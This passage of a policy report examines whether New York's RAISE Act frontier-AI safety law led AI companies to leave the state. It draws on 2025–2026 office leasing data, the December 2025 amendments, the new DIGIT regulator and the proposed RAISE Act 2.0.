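The warnings about New York closely resembled those about SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that partly inspired the RAISE Act. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. No leading developer made that prediction under its own name in the New York letters of 2025. Wiener replied that moving away would not help a company avoid the bill, because it would apply to any company doing business in California. The same reasoning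 applies to the RAISE Act.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September over concerns that it could stifle innovation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). The episode shows that a developer was willing to make the warning, but because the bill never took effect, it doesn't show whether companies would have left.

SB 1047 was also the stricter bill. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and its duties extended to some altered versions of their models. Encode pointed out that New York's bill dropped the rules on altered models and created no new regulator. (The amended Act does create one.) Predictions that companies would leave hardly changed even though New York's bill was less strict, which suggests that opponents were objecting to state regulation of AI in general as much as to the particular text.

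The two states also faced different risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California could have lost head offices and thousands of jobs. In New York, those companies mainly sell their products, so the greater risk was that they would withhold a model.

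## What happened after the law was signed, December 2025 to December 2026

### The December negotiations

No company had to decide whether to stay in New York under the June bill, because Hochul replaced it. In December 2025 she sent the legislature a version with the original text crossed out and a near copy of California's SB 53 in its place, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. AI companies and start-ups had been urging her to move the bill closer to the California law. Gounardes later told San Francisco Public Press that her office had insisted on the change and that the sponsors had failed to talk it out of this.

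The sponsors did keep a few provisions that California lacks. In New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they pointed to the 72-hour deadline, the new office funded by developers' fees, its power to write rules, and the higher fines for repeat violations. San Francisco Public Press called the two laws "nearly indistinguishable in their regulatory effect", while the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), called some of New York's provisions "a marked departure". For a company choosing where to do business in 2026, the Public Press description seems closer, since the extra duties are small. Wiley's may turn out to be right if the new office uses its rule-writing power heavily.

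Neither Axios nor San Francisco Public Press reported that fear of losing AI companies had influenced Hochul. She publicly gave consistency as her reason. Andrews quoted her in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* as saying that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

San Francisco Public Press described other kinds of pressure, including money that Leading the Future gave to Hochul's re-election campaign. She also raised funds in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, one of the group's main backers, and Julie Samuels, the head of Tech:NYC. The bill's supporters raised money for her too, bringing in nearly $250,000 at an October dinner that Bores co-hosted. Gounardes said the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community". That pressure may well have included the warning about lost start-ups, which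 venture capitalists had been making for much of the year, but he did not say so.

Reactions to the signing were friendly. Tech:NYC (2025), which had said in June that the bill would squander New York's lead, called the alignment with California "a positive step". A few weeks later, Tech:NYC (2026) praised Hochul for a future in which New York "remains the premier destination for tech". OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support, according to Andrews. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a single national standard but called the two state laws "a big step in the right direction".

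The amendments make the forecast harder to test, because the critics had predicted what companies would do under the June bill, and an amended version had replaced it by Christmas. If companies stayed in 2026, the critics could say the amendments were the reason.

### Offices and staff

Anthropic made the largest known commitment to New York after the Act was signed. The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026) reported in July that the company was taking all 16 stories of 330 Hudson Street in Manhattan, a 466,000-square-foot building with room for 1,700 workers. Anthropic planned to double its New York staff to 1,000 by the end of the year. It signed the lease more than three months after the amended Act became law, so it knew what the state would require.

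The new building is about 31 times the size of Anthropic's existing office in the city, which The Real Deal put at 15,000 square feet. That ratio probably overstates the growth. If Anthropic was doubling to 1,000 people, it already had about 500. They would have had 30 square feet each in that office, so many of them must have been working elsewhere. The staffing figure is a better measure, but it was a plan. Deloitte, the Financial Times and a marketing agency had to move out before Anthropic could move in.

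Anthropic was unlikely to leave in protest. It was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to San Francisco Public Press, and it later backed a group that supported Bores. OpenAI was more likely to leave, because its president helped fund the campaign against Bores. OpenAI leased 90,000 square feet in SoHo for its first New York office in October 2024, according to Commercial Observer's *AI Firm OpenAI Inks Deal for 90K-SF Office at Kushner’s Puck Building* (2024). Gounardes introduced the bill five months later. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *NYC Offices Cash In on AI Rush as Companies Boost Leasing 152%* (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir among the companies that had been hiring and adding office space in the city.

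Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco AI developer led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, leased its first New York office, near Union Square. Davis (2026) reported the lease in August in *AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab Takes 22K SF at 79 Fifth Avenue*. The company has advertised in *Executive Business Partner* for an assistant to support "several technical leaders" there, so the office seems to be for more than sales. Andreessen Horowitz led the company's $2 billion funding round in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab*. The investor belonged to the American Innovators Network, which had warned that the bill would drive start-ups out of the state. Investors don't usually choose their companies' offices, but the law did not stop Thinking Machines Lab from opening one in New York.

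The property firms JLL and Colliers both recorded faster AI leasing in Manhattan in 2026 than in 2025, though their counts differ. JLL's figures appear in Schiavo's *Manhattan Subleasing Tightens as AI Firms Fuel Office Growth in Q2* (2026). Colliers' figures appear in Commercial Observer's *Manhattan’s Tech Sector Notched a Record Number of Lease Deals in 2025* (2026) and CRE Daily's *NYC Office Leasing Hits Best First Half Since 2002* (2026).

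| Square feet leased | JLL | Colliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies, all of 2025 | 845,000 | About 790,000 (12.1% of tech leasing) |
| AI companies, first half of 2026 | 719,200 (preliminary, to late June) | 1.5 million |
| All tenants, first half of 2026 | 17 million | 22.8 million |
| AI companies' share of the total | 4% | 7% |

JLL's count ends before Anthropic finalized its lease. Adding that building would bring JLL's 2026 figure to almost 1.2 million square feet, 40% above the 2025 total.

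Many of the tenants in these reports are not frontier developers. Clay sells an AI tool for sales teams, Agentio works in advertising, and Tennr makes software for health care. Such companies normally have no duties under the Act, so their leases are little evidence of how it affects the companies it covers. The leases are still evidence against the broadest warnings, such as the Chamber of Progress's description of the bill as "an eviction notice" for start-ups.

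Technology companies signed 235 leases in Manhattan in 2025, 80 more than in the previous record year. For about half of 2025, Hochul had yet to decide on the June bill, which was stricter than the law she signed. The leases are only weak evidence of how the stricter bill affected companies, because AI companies took only about an eighth of the space, and many tenants probably expected Hochul to soften the bill or had never heard of it.

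None of this reporting identifies a company that said it left New York because of the RAISE Act. But property reporters mostly write about the leases that companies sign, and they could have missed a start-up with ten employees moving to Austin.

### How much the leasing figures prove

AI companies expanded in many places at once. Technology companies accounted for nearly 23% of all US office leasing in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other industry, according to CBRE research summarized in *AI Boom Sparks Powerful Office Leasing Revival in Major U.S. Cities* (Gerrity, 2026). A national boom could hide a loss caused by the Act. If AI leasing had doubled in New York but quadrupled in comparable cities without such a law, the critics could still be right. Comparing New York with those cities would be better evidence than New York's total, but it still could not show what would have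 happened in New York without the Act.

AI companies are also a modest part of the Manhattan office market. Davis (2026) reports in *Law Firms and Manhattan Office Leasing* that law firms had taken 17.1% of the space leased in the borough by early June. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett alone leased 916,000 square feet, nearly twice as much as Anthropic. In October, Getlen (2026) reported in *How Bad Would an AI Bust Be for New York’s Office Market?* that AI companies "do not account for that much leasing". Their share is larger in some districts. Technology companies, led by AI companies, took 56% of the space leased around Madison Square and Union Square, according to *Tech Tenants Make Up 56% of This NYC Submarket’s Leasing Activity* (Davis, 2026). Manhattan's total leasing is therefore a poor measure of the Act's effect, because law firms and banks might still fill the offices even if AI companies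 stopped coming altogether.

Even a signed lease is weaker evidence of a long stay than it used to be. In *New generation of AI tenants rewrites culture of office leasing*, Cryan and Neely (2026) found that some AI start-ups ask for short terms or the right to end a lease early.

California offers a better test in one respect, because SB 53 has applied there since January 2026. In the first three months under the law, AI companies accounted for nearly 40% of San Francisco's office deal volume, according to Cryan and Neely. Across the city, tenants took up 1.6 million square feet more than they gave up. Many of the tenants probably signed with SB 53 already in force, since Cryan and Neely reported that deals that once took six months now often close in under 30 days, though companies may have planned some of this before the law applied. JLL expects AI companies' space in the city to double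 by 2030.

California's experience suggests that a law requiring safety frameworks and incident reports doesn't drive AI companies' offices away, at least in its first months. But San Francisco is the center of the industry, and a company may put up with a law there that it would not accept in New York. SB 53 is also much milder than the June bill, so we can't infer from it what the June bill's ban on releasing dangerous models would have done.

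Liz Hart, who runs North American leasing at the property firm Newmark, told Cryan and Neely that AI companies were looking for space in New York and San Francisco at the same time to "capture the talent". Her account supports Encode's 2025 claim that access to talent would keep companies in New York, though a broker has an interest in describing strong demand.

### Preparations for January 2027

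The new office in the Department of Financial Services is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office would also recommend changes to the Act. At the announcement, Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

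DIGIT opened registration on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch, and large frontier developers have until January 1 to register. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI safety unit that will lead enforcement of the Act. Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's economic justice division, will run it, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit will also help enforce other state laws, including rules on chatbots for children.

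The register could provide the first official evidence of which large developers are staying in the New York market, since a company planning to leave before January would have little reason to sign up. In early December 2026, the deadline was still a few weeks away.

A week before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. The order announced a task force to challenge such laws in court. Members of Congress have also circulated a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would override state rules. If either effort succeeds, New York's law may not last long enough for anyone to see whether it would have driven companies out.

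### Access to models

Spangler and StateScoop described the preparations for the law but mentioned no model that a developer had withheld from New Yorkers because of it. This is weak evidence that none was withheld, since neither was writing about which models people could use. A developer of an open-weight model could also exclude New York, much as Meta did with Europe, in a line of its licence that few reporters would read.

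Neither side had much reason to expect a withdrawal in 2026. The Act did not yet apply, so nobody could be fined for offering a model in the state, and the version that takes effect in January 2027 has no release ban. The absence of known withdrawals in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence of who was right in 2025. The first useful evidence will come when developers release new frontier models after January 1, particularly open-weight ones, and either include New York or leave it out.

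### Investment and the data center pause

The evidence on investment is even weaker. Cryan and Neely ranked New York second to San Francisco in both the number of AI companies and the capital invested in them. The ranking shows that New York has a large AI industry, but a ranking for one year cannot show whether the state's share rose or fell after the law was signed.

Even comparing New York's share of AI investment before and after the law was signed could mislead, because a few very large deals dominate the total. Suppose New York companies raised $10 billion in a year when AI companies nationwide raised $100 billion. If one San Francisco developer then raised another $50 billion, New York's share would fall from 10% to under 7%, even if no investor had avoided the state. Counting the new companies that receive funding, or leaving out the largest deals, would better show whether founders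 were going elsewhere.

The investors who feared that the RAISE Act would lead to more regulation were partly right. In October 2026 Hochul signed a law restricting chatbots for minors, and Gounardes is already sponsoring a stricter successor to the RAISE Act. But in November Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Other states are adding rules too. StateScoop reported that in September Governor Newsom ordered California officials to speed up a system of independent safety audits, and Chip Dispatch reported that an Illinois law would take effect in 2027. An investor trying to avoid such regulation would have fewer large states to choose from than in 2025.

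In July 2026 Hochul ordered a one-year pause on building large data centers, according to Spangler. The pause affects investment much more directly than the RAISE Act does, because a company that wants to start building one during that year has to wait or go to another state. If data center spending moves to Pennsylvania before the pause ends, the pause is the obvious explanation, and critics would be wrong to blame the RAISE Act.

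The pause does not stop a company from renting offices or hiring researchers in Manhattan, or from serving New Yorkers with a model that runs in another state. Anthropic finalized its lease in the same month as the order. If investors treat both the pause and the RAISE Act as signs that the state is hostile to AI, venture funding might fall in late 2026 or 2027, and researchers would struggle to tell which policy had caused it.

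### RAISE Act 2.0

The proposed successor, which Gounardes sponsors with Assembly member Jordan Wright, would bring back some of what the sponsors gave up. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reported in November that it was in the Senate Rules Committee. It would require:

- quarterly reports on computing resources and on the use of AI to automate AI research;
- notice within 72 hours when risk or research automation increases significantly;
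- risk assessments every 90 days, and safety examiners whom the state would license.

Regulators could also restrict some computing activities when serious risks arise.

BKReader quoted no opponents, so its report does not show whether they are repeating the warning that companies would leave. The nearest recent comparison is the lobbying against the accuracy bill. According to Campbell, trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others argued that the bill might violate the constitution, and Hochul gave a similar reason for her veto. Campbell mentioned no threat to leave the state.

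The warning would be more plausible for this bill than for the amended Act. Fines would reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A first violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, well above the $245 million that Anthropic might have earned in New York in 2025. But that is only about a tenth of what Anthropic would earn there in a year at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. The large AI companies would probably also object to the examiners, since Bores said in 2025 that they had refused to accept outside audits.

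The power to restrict computing could also give developers a reason to relocate. Under the current Act, a developer that sells to New Yorkers gains almost nothing by moving its staff to New Jersey. If the new power covered only computing done in New York, or research run from there, a developer could reduce its exposure to the restrictions by doing that work in another state.
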